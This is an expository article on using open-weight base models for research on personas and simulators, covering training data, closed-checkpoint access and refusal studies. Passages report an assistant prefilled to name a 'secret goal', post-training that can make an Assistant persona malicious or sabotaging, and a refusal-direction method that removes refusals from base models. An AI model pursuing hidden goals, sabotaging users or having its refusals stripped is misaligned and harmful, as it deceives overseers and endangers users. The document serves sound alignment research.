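# Open-weight base models as substitutes for closed ones in research on simulators and personas

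## Base models, personas and the loss of access to closed checkpoints

A base model is a language model that has only gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It therefore continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed role. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an instruct model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answers questions and follows requests. Researchers who study how one network can write as many different characters often prefer the base model, because post-training makes the model write mostly as one character. Such a character, or a stable set of traits in a model's text, is usually called a persona.

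The base models behind the leading commercial assistants are closed. Their makers keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private and rarely let outsiders query a pre-post-training checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before post-training began. Outside researchers therefore mostly work with open-weight base models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and those from Mistral and DeepSeek, which anyone who accepts the license can download and run. How well these models substitute for closed ones depends on the research question, and the questions come from a particular account of what a base model is.

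### Many authors, one predictor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability, p, that it assigns to the token that came next in the training text. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log p over all of that text. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities for the next token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

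Characters appear nowhere in that objective. They come in through the documents, because documents have authors, and the beginning of a document is good evidence about what sort of person wrote it. Call the author *a*. The best possible prediction is then a weighted average over authors:

p(xᵢ | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) · p(xᵢ | context, a)

The first factor is a guess about who is writing, and the second is a prediction of how that writer would continue. A network that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it computed this sum, though it need not do so explicitly.

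In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy case small enough to check. It uses a hypothetical encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists things that author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote them.

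The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so no single set of beliefs could predict it, but the opening lines of an article reveal its author's type. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author writes an A proposition half the time, and five A propositions in a row make an A-type author 32 times as likely as an O-type one. The trained network reproduced this structure. Of the articles it generated, 31% fit an A-type author, 33% fit a B-type author, and 36% fit only an O-type author. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Andreas then overwrote the starting state with the average state from A-type articles, and the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

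This network can write as a believer in A or in B, depending on the state it starts from, so it would be odd to ask what it believes.

The evidence from real text, which is much messier, is less clear. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The neuron predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a star rating, and setting the neuron's value by hand made the generated reviews favorable or hostile. But Andreas also prints a sample that no coherent author would write, in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and, a sentence later, remembers her mother always making it for her.

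Andreas also gives a pair of prompts about a person named Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts in the generated text that the two will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text adds that this is wrong. The pair nicely shows one model keeping two people's beliefs apart. But Andreas got the text from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruct model, so it is weak evidence about base models. Papers in this literature often present a theory about base models but take their examples from whatever model the author could access.

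### What post-training changes

Given only the line "What is the capital of France?", an instruct model answers "Paris." A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since on the web such a line is often part of a quiz.

A base model can have the knowledge to answer a question but need a suitable prompt to produce the answer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple one: a short preamble announcing a conversation with a helpful and knowledgeable AI, some sample dialogue in the format of a play script, and then the question. The likeliest continuation of that document is a correct answer, and the method doesn't change the model's weights. Askell and colleagues used it in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations.

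Post-training changes the weights. It usually combines several methods, in an order that differs between companies:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on dialogues with good replies.
- Preference optimization starts from two replies to the same request, of which a person or another model has picked the better, and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.
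- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own replies, scores them with an automatic check or with a second model that predicts human ratings, and makes high-scoring replies more probable.

Some companies also train models for personality itself. Anthropic introduced a "character training" step with Claude 3, according to a passage quoted in the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

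Supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to imitate text, unlike preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A base model's probabilities estimate how a document would continue. After either of those two methods, they also reflect what earned a good score, so researchers who use the probabilities as data can no longer treat them as a plain forecast of human writing. Shanahan and colleagues add that the training that makes a dialogue system safer can also dampen its creativity.

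### The simulator view

Writers on AI safety used to sort imagined future systems into agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* (recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*) that GPT models belong to a different type, the simulator, which generates plausible continuations of whatever situation the text describes. An agent or an oracle can appear in the text as a character. Janus called such characters simulacra and strictly distinguished them from the system that generates them.

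Shanahan and colleagues gave the idea its most careful academic treatment. They start from the idea of role-play but object that the word suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance, which a base model has not done. At every point, a range of characters could have produced the text so far, and each new token narrows that range. They call this a superposition of simulacra, and it corresponds to the term p(a | context) in the formula above.

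"Role play with large language models" compares a persona to the object in a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model commits to no object and only keeps its answers consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the previous answers. On this view a persona works the same way, so someone who generates ten continuations of the same opening may get ten somewhat different narrators, all compatible with it.

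Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the system could easily avoid this problem by writing the object down in a hidden note before the game starts. Current assistants that reason at length before they reply can do this. The argument therefore holds best for a model that writes its answers without hidden reasoning, which is how researchers normally run a base model.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals. On their account, a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot shows that the base model can support a nasty character, but does not reveal the model's true nature, because the model has no authentic voice of its own. One striking output from a base model therefore describes only one character under one prompt, and a researcher needs many samples from many prompts to say anything about the model.

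Shanahan and colleagues offer their vocabulary as a way to describe behavior, and take no position on whether the characters exist as explicit representations inside the network. But Andreas claims that models do sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that these representations cause the text that follows. His claim is riskier and more useful, because a researcher with the weights can look for those representations.

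Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), have since extended the picture to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide variety of characters, drawn from the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character.

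The formal version in *The Persona Selection Model* treats post-training as updating on evidence. Pretraining leaves behind a distribution over hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example pairs an input *x* with a reply *y*, and a hypothesis *h* gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts that reply. In Bayesian notation,

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

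If the training replies contain insecure code that no one asked for, the hypotheses that the Assistant is malicious or likes to sabotage people become more probable. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the Assistant can vary between conversations. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools. They leave open how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains, and there is evidence on both sides.

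### Questions that need a base model

Research on P(h), the distribution before the update, requires the base model. Researchers who only want to know how a deployed assistant behaves should study the assistant instead.

The range of personas before post-training is the clearest example of what researchers can't learn from the finished model alone. An assistant that is polite in 99 replies out of 100 may come from a base model whose assistant characters were polite 95 times in 100, or only 20, and its replies would look the same either way. Asking the instruct model to play someone else doesn't help much, since the result may be the Assistant's idea of a pirate, which could differ a good deal from the pirates the base model would have written.

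The same ambiguity affects claims about what post-training removes. If an instruct model writes every villain as misunderstood, post-training may have suppressed its ability to write real villains, or the model may never have had that ability. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to run the same test on the instruct model and the base model it was made from.

Base models could also help test where the Assistant's traits come from. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's goal in writing about AI risk. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal, and conclude that the model drew on stories about AI from its pretraining data. They give a similar explanation for why Claude Sonnet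 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" when a user asks why humans crave sugar. These are reasonable inferences, but a more direct test would give Opus 4's base model the same opening words and measure how often it continues with paperclips.

Anthropic's staff can run that test. Marks and colleagues print a passage of office intrigue completed by the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model, in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. People outside Anthropic cannot generate more text from that model. They can sometimes get text in the style of a base model from an instruct model, because certain inputs make it stop writing as the Assistant, but they cannot tell how closely that text resembles the base model's output without access to the base model.

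### How outsiders lost the closed checkpoints

OpenAI once served code-davinci-002, which researchers treated as the GPT-3.5 base model, through its free Codex beta. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, about a hundred papers had used Codex when OpenAI announced on a Monday in March 2023 that it would end support that Thursday. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported that, after protests, chief executive Sam Altman promised to keep the model available to researchers. A forum notice, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, invited safety researchers and creative writers to apply for access through an intermediary.

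The GPT-4 base model was harder to access. OpenAI made it available "very selectively," according to a forum thread, *Impressions from base GPT-4*. At the time of the thread, Janus, who had used the model, was still waiting for permission to share its outputs.

Little of this remains at OpenAI in late 2026. The company also sold a public base model, davinci-002. Microsoft retired it from its Azure cloud in January 2025, and a third-party list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives September 28, 2026 as its shutdown date at OpenAI. OpenAI's own list of upcoming shutdowns omits it, perhaps because the model has already been shut down. OpenAI's research grants cover only publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. In July 2026 the company offered 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, but Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026)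 pointed out that this does not meet AI researchers' request for weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

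## The open base checkpoints and what their training data contain

Researchers can't access the closed base models, so they choose among those that companies and institutes have released. These differ in size, license, whether an instruct model made from the same weights is also available, and how much outsiders know about the training text. Uncertainty about the training text causes the most trouble, because many recent base models were trained on a lot of text written by chatbots or written to train them.

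### The checkpoints

The table lists base models that persona researchers use or could use. Sizes are in billions (B) or trillions (T) of total parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Many of the larger models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A matched instruct model is one that the same developer made from the base model in that row.

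| Base model | Released | Size | License | Matched instruct model | Intermediate checkpoints | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Sept. 2023 | 7B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Mixtral | Dec. 2023, Apr. 2024 | 47B, 141B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Gemma 2 | June–July 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's own terms | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Meta's own license | Yes | No | No |
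| Qwen2.5 | Sept. 2024 | 0.5B to 72B | Apache 2.0 for most sizes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec. 2024 | 671B | DeepSeek's own license | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan. 2025 | 24B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3 | Apr. 2025 | 0.6B to 14B, and 30B | Apache 2.0 | Yes, but the 32B and 235B models have no public base | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | Modified MIT | Yes | No | No |
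| Apertus | Sept. 2025 | 8B, 70B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo-3 | Nov. 2025 | 7B, 32B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trinity Large | Jan. 2026 | 398B | Apache 2.0 | Yes, lightly post-trained | One, at 10T tokens | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 284B, 1.6T | MIT | Yes | No | No |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses allow almost any use, including publishing modified weights. Meta and Google attach their own conditions, such as lists of prohibited uses, but these rarely interfere with academic work.

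Only Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, and OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, come with both their training data and checkpoints from different points in training. Neither is larger than 70 billion parameters, so researchers who want something closer to a frontier base model have to rely on the developer's description of its training data. Few academic groups own the hardware to run a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

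### Missing pairs

Many research designs need both a base model and its instruct model, but developers don't always release both. DeepSeek did in 2026. The download table on its model card lists base versions of V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro. DeepSeek distributes the base models in a mostly 8-bit number format and the instruct models in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, so they differ in rounding as well as in post-training. The rounding difference probably has little effect on the text they generate, but researchers comparing their internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) should check whether it affects their results.

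Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, seems instead to have stopped releasing base checkpoints. Its 2025 collection *Kimi-K2* contains a base and an instruct model, each with a trillion parameters, an unusually large matched pair. The company released the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that always reasons before it replies, and mentions no base checkpoint.

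The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base, which roughly matches V4-Pro-Base on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. This base model is harder to classify because the abstract links only to the main model's page, so it is unclear whether outside researchers can download it.

Missing base checkpoints limited one study of assistant personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, and looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates the default assistant from the other characters. They needed base models to test whether this direction exists before post-training, but Alibaba has not released one for Qwen 3 32B, and Meta released Llama 3.3 only as an instruct model. They therefore ran the base-model tests on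 Gemma 2 27B and the older Llama 3.1 70B.

This leaves gaps in the argument. When Lu and colleagues pushed the three instruct models away from their assistant character, Qwen was the most likely to claim a human life, with a birthplace and years of work experience. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether that comes from Qwen's pretraining or from something Alibaba did later. For Llama, they took the direction from the 3.1 instruct model and applied it to the 3.1 base. Those two models are a matched pair, but they are not the pair whose conversations Lu and colleagues studied in the rest of the paper.

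Gemma is the only one of the three models that the researchers could trace back to its base version. To map the whole space of roles in the base model, they had it read role-play written by the instruct model, since a base model doesn't take instructions to play a role. This is a sensible workaround, but the base model may represent characters it writes itself differently from the instruct model's versions.

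Switching to a smaller Qwen 3 model with a public base would not fully fix the design either. Alibaba post-trained those smaller models mostly by distillation, which means training them to imitate its larger Qwen 3 models, and outsiders can't trace those larger models back to a base model.

### Instructions before post-training

Comparing a matched pair of base and post-trained models shows cleanly what post-training did only if the base model had no such training before. Recent base models often have had some.

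The reason is a phase that developers call mid-training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, stays high for most of pretraining and then falls, which is called annealing. Developers save some of their best data for this last stretch, typically including mathematics, code and scientific text, and often also questions with answers and instructions with replies.

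*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes these instruction data as structured like post-training data. It cites experiments in which making them about 1% of the training samples greatly reduced how much instruction tuning the model needed afterwards, so such a model is already partly trained as an assistant before post-training begins.

One percent of an annealing mixture can also be a lot of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, documents its training recipe in unusual detail. Its annealing run used about 50 billion tokens, half of them ordinary web text that the model had not yet seen and the rest more specialized text, much of it scientific. One percent of that run would be 500 million tokens, or a million replies of 500 tokens each. The mixture did contain instruction-like data, which was included to train the models on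 the format of the tests used to evaluate them.

A developer who includes exchanges between a user and a helpful assistant in the training data can still honestly call the result a base model, because it has only been trained to predict the next token of a document. But after training on a million of these exchanges, the model will strongly predict that the text following the word "Assistant" is a helpful assistant's reply.

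Developers can put much character into pretraining this way. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful. A language model rewrote each page as a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and briefly explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text and measures the effect before any fine-tuning. In a test designed to elicit harmful continuations, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against two models trained with such reflections. All three are base models by the usual definition, so a persona researcher who used the third without reading its documentation might conclude that language models are cautious by default.

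### Two checkpoints from one run

The American company Arcee AI released two base checkpoints from one training run of Trinity Large, allowing a rare comparison of the same model before and after the last stretch of training. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate began to fall. *Trinity-Large-Base* is the finished base model after 17 trillion tokens, with annealing and a context window extended from 8,192 to 512,000 tokens.

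Arcee AI writes in its announcement, *Trinity Large*, that most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data, but the earlier checkpoint, TrueBase, was trained on none. The company recommends TrueBase to anyone who wants to know what a model learns from pretraining data alone.

A natural reading is that TrueBase lacks instruction data and Base contains it, so that a comparison of the two would isolate its effect. The model cards don't support this. The card for Base also gives "None" under instruction data. The cards and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) give other differences between the two checkpoints:

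- Base has read 7 trillion more tokens.
- Its later data contain a larger share of code, mathematics and science.
- Its learning rate has come down, which usually makes a model's predictions more accurate.
- It has had the extra training for long texts.

These changes affect scores on knowledge and mathematics much more than scores on everyday language. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge, TrueBase scores 51.6% and Base 66.0%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, TrueBase scores 48.2% and Base 65.2%. On Winogrande, an everyday language test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, TrueBase scores 81.5% and Base 80.8%, a difference within the margin of error. If Base wrote more convincing scientists than TrueBase, the simplest explanation would be that Base knows more science.

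Despite its name, TrueBase was also trained partly on text generated by language models. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the data company DatologyAI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens in three phases, and Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of them. DatologyAI used language models to generate over 8 trillion tokens for the mix. About 6.5 trillion of those are rewritten web pages, some turned into questions and answers and some rewritten in a more instructive tone.

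Neither Arcee AI nor its partners give the share of synthetic text in the first 10 trillion tokens, but the published figures imply a rough minimum. The three phases of the full mix hold 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. If all of the synthetic text went into the mix once, the last two phases could hold at most 7 trillion tokens of it, so at least a trillion must be in the first, the phase TrueBase comes from. (The announcement gives slightly different phase lengths, but either way TrueBase stops no later than the first change of data.) The real amount is probably much larger, since most of the synthetic text is rewritten web material and the later phases moved away from general web text.

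So TrueBase was probably trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of model-written prose, including explanations in question-and-answer form. Whether that counts as instruction data is partly a matter of definition. The patient, well-organized explainer in this prose resembles an assistant, even though no one intended the text for training one and it may contain no character called the Assistant. TrueBase is still among the better large checkpoints for this research, but researchers who use it should claim only that no instruction data was deliberately included in its training.

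### Text that chatbots wrote

Trinity's developers at least say how much synthetic text they made. For most models, the public record is a few sentences in a technical report.

Alibaba disclosed that the pretraining data of Qwen2 included text generated by its earlier Qwen1.5 models, along with "high-quality multi-task instruction data." For Qwen3, it had older Qwen models write trillions of tokens of training data, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. The Qwen bases are popular in persona research because they come in many sizes, but they are a poor choice for studying a model that has not been trained on assistant-style text.

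DeepSeek's approach, as described, looks more cautious. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, built on the data for DeepSeek-V3, with filters that remove mass-produced and templated web pages. The stated reason is the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of other models. Such filters should catch spam sites but seem less likely to catch a single ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum. DeepSeek also added agentic data during mid-training to improve the model's coding. These data are records of a model carrying out tasks step by step, usually with an assistant as the main character.

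Even developers who don't deliberately add assistant text to their training data get some from the web. People have been posting ChatGPT's replies online since its release in November 2022. Meta collected the pretraining data for Llama 3.1 up to the end of 2023, so the data cover the first year of these posts. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This may be why some open models have sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, though deliberately training on ChatGPT's output would have the same effect.

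An assistant persona can get into a base model in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. Instruction data are concentrated in mid-training, so using an earlier checkpoint avoids them. Synthetic rewrites may appear throughout the corpus, in which case an earlier checkpoint would not avoid them. The number of stray assistant transcripts in web data depends on when the data were collected, and only text from before late 2022 is reasonably free of them.

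### Base models that refuse

Refusals are the best-studied assistant-like behavior in base models. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested a common assumption among researchers that models learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B) and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI."

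On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and the chat models made from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

Kissane and colleagues then averaged a model's activations over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction." Adding this direction to a base model's activations as it generated text raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, and so did removing the direction computed from the chat model. For those two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

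Meta gathered nearly all of the first LLaMA's training text before ChatGPT existed, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests it was given. So leaked chatbot transcripts can't fully explain refusals in base models.

But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, wrote long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. When Kissane and colleagues used the base model's own direction to induce more refusals, the model often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help, which they call an "incompetent refusal." They caution that LLaMA 1 is weaker than the other two models and sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its odd behavior might come from low ability rather than the date of its data. The evidence also comes from only one model.

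A reader of the post suggested that a base model that has never seen a chatbot might still refuse harmful requests because human assistants also turn them down. When the model sees the label "Assistant", it predicts what a human assistant would say. It would likely predict a "henchman" to be less scrupulous. This explanation fits the simulator view well and is easy to test by changing only the label.

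The prompt affects how often a base model refuses. In a follow-up, Kissane and colleagues tested Pythia 12B, a research model trained on a public corpus from before ChatGPT. With bare labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When they added a two-sentence introduction describing a chat with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, though often in the incompetent way. This makes it hard to assign a base model a single refusal rate, and Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures.

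After publication, they also learned from a comment by the researcher Lawrence Chan that modern pretraining sets may be filtered or contain synthetic data. Google, for example, removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from the data for Gemma 2. If a filter removes conversations in which someone helps with a crime, a larger share of the remaining conversations will show people declining to help. Training on that data would teach a model to refuse even if the data contained no chatbot transcripts.

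One observation in the study could serve as a quick test of whether other base models were trained on chat data. Every chat model uses a fixed conversation format, with special markers around each turn. The Qwen base model handled Qwen's chat format without trouble, while the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed Gemma's format a little. A base model that handles its family's chat format well has very likely seen it in training. Failure is weaker evidence that a model saw no assistant dialogues, since it may have seen them in another format.

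### What the difference between base and instruct measures

Take any behavior that can be counted, such as refusals. Call its rate r_b in the base model and r_i in the instruct model. Now imagine a third model with the same size and general knowledge that never read a word of assistant text, and call its rate r₀. The full effect of assistant text is then

r_i − r₀ = (r_b − r₀) + (r_i − r_b)

A researcher who has only a released base model and its post-trained version can see what changed after pretraining, but not how assistant text in the pretraining data had already affected the base model.

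With the averages from Kissane and colleagues, the second bracket is 90 − 48 = 42 percentage points. If a model without assistant text would never refuse (r₀ = 0), the first bracket is 48 points, and more than half of the effect happened before post-training began. If such a model would refuse 48% of the time (r₀ = 48), the first bracket is zero. The LLaMA 1 results suggest that r₀ can be fairly high, and the Pythia results suggest that it can be low, but both depend on the prompt.

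When the earlier assistant text and post-training shift a trait in the same direction, the base-instruct difference understates the total effect of assistant text. It still measures what the developer's final stage added, which is all that some studies need. But finding no difference doesn't show that the trait comes from human writing, because it may come from a few hundred million tokens of instruction data that the developer added in the last weeks of pretraining.

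The same problem affects the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training updates a prior distribution P(h) over what the Assistant is like. In a Qwen base model, this distribution already reflects many assistant replies, so a researcher who samples from it measures something between the prior and the final result. The order of evidence doesn't affect the result of Bayesian updating, so the boundary a company draws between pretraining and post-training has no special status in the theory. But anyone who wants to know what human writing alone implies about an AI assistant needs to know which evidence came from humans.

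### Separating the causes

The easiest way to avoid chatbot text in the training data is to use an old checkpoint. LLaMA 1, Pythia and GPT-2 were trained on essentially no text from modern chatbots, so whatever they do when a prompt introduces an AI assistant comes from human writing, including science fiction and customer service scripts. But they are worse than newer models at nearly everything, and a difference between LLaMA 1 and a 2025 model could come from ability, filtering, chatbot text or all three.

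Checkpoints from before annealing help test whether a behavior came from instruction data added late in training. If the behavior is already present in TrueBase, or in an OLMo-3 checkpoint from before mid-training, the late data did not create it. If it appears only in the finished base model, mid-training is the main candidate, though that model has also trained on more tokens and at a lower learning rate. Using an early checkpoint does not remove the influence of chatbot text in the earlier web data.

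OLMo-3's developers also released checkpoints from several stages of post-training, so a researcher can measure a trait before and after mid-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after the later steps. With only the usual matched pair of base and post-trained models, a trait that rises sharply during mid-training would appear to be a trait of the base model.

The cleanest method is to train two models that differ only in the data in question. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) does this with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They start on C4, a web corpus from 2019 that predates ChatGPT. Some then train on a mixture with added material, in one case FLAN, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. A control model continues on C4 for the same number of tokens with every other setting unchanged. The two Trinity checkpoints lack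 such a control. However, the experiments concern skills and forgetting, and models this small can't sustain much of a character. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for personas in models large enough to make them interesting, which would cost much more.

Because the training corpora of Apertus and OLMo-3 are published, a researcher who finds that one of these base models calls itself an AI can search the corpus for the phrases it uses and see whether they come from forum posts, synthetic data or novels. The search will miss chatbot replies that don't contain those phrases, so it gives only a minimum for the amount of assistant text in the corpus. Outsiders can't establish even this minimum for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, because their corpora are unpublished.

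## Llama 3.1 405B base as a hosted research model

Researchers outside AI labs who want text from a very large base model have mostly used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta published both the base weights and an instruct model made from them, so researchers could compare a large model before and after instruction tuning. A cloud company soon began selling access to the base model by the token, so researchers didn't need their own hardware. The weights are still available in late 2026, but the cheap hosted access has ended.

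### What Meta trained

Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives its main specifications. The 405B is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in computing every token. Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2. These figures fit a common rule of thumb for dense models, in which training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

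6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.56 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was about 8,000 tokens for most of pretraining. A later stage extended it to about 128,000. Roughly half of the training tokens are general knowledge, a quarter are mathematics and reasoning, 17% are code, and 8% are in languages other than English.

Some of Meta's data choices probably affect which characters the model writes well. Meta removed adult sites and sites it rated as harmful, and reduced the share of topics that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. It also used Llama 2's chat model to label whether web pages met its quality requirements, then trained a faster classifier on those labels. This filtering doesn't necessarily add assistant dialogue to the data, but it may favor human-written pages that an assistant model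 would score highly. Outsiders can't measure the effect without the corpus.

Meta also annealed the model on a mixture with extra high-quality code and mathematics. *Getting Started with Base Models*, a volunteer guide, lists the Llama models as "annealed" and warns that annealing makes a base model less useful for direct use, but it offers no measurements. Meta separately tested annealing on the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, which it left out of the final mixture. This raised the 8B model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4% but hardly changed the 405B's. The result suggests that a small amount of data late in training changes a large model less, at least in mathematics, but it isn't direct evidence about characters.

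The benchmark scores usually quoted for "Llama 3.1 405B" belong to the instruct model. On the base model's Hugging Face page, a contributor proposed adding a score of 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same score for the instruct model, so the proposed score is probably not the base model's.

### Memory and rounding

To run a model quickly, a server has to hold all of its weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Meta trained the 405B with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

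- At 16 bits, the weights take 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB.
- At 8 bits, they take 405 GB.
- A standard server node with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB.

The 16-bit model therefore needs two such nodes, while the 8-bit model fits on one and leaves 235 GB for the text it is processing. Meta made an 8-bit version for this reason, and Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* noted on launch day that it could at least run on a single server-class node. Newer GPUs have more memory, but people still often choose the smaller format. For example, *Llama 3.1 405B*, the cloud company Vultr's guide to running the base weights, splits an 8-bit version across eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

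Converting weights to fewer bits, called quantization, rounds them, and this slightly changes the probabilities that researchers want to study. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the odds between two tokens i and j depend on the difference between their scores:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

If rounding shifts that difference by 0.02, the odds change by about 2%. How much this matters depends on what the researcher measures.

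If a study counts how often a trait appears in 8,000 continuations and the true rate is 10%, the standard error would be about 0.34 percentage points even if the samples were independent. If rounding changed the odds of the trait by 2%, the rate would move by only 0.18 points, which the study couldn't detect.

Rounding is more of a problem for a study that computes the probability of a whole passage, because the log-probabilities of all its tokens are added together. If each of 500 tokens is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is off by 5, and the passage looks about 150 times too likely or too unlikely. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but the errors may not be random. Rounding can also change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. If a program always picks the most likely token, the rest of its output may then be very different.

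Researchers comparing the base model with the instruct model should run both at the same precision. They can also run a hundred of their prompts at both 8 and 16 bits to check whether rounding affects what they are measuring.

### The hosts

Hyperbolic, a company that rents out GPUs, offered Llama 3.1 405B for free when Meta released it, with up to 200 requests a minute. Its announcement doesn't specify whether this was the base or the instruct version. According to YesPress' *Hyperbolic*, a rather promotional company profile, Hyperbolic added the base model in August 2024 at full 16-bit precision. The profile also describes Hyperbolic as the only company supplying it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. *Getting Started with Base Models* also recommended Hyperbolic to newcomers.

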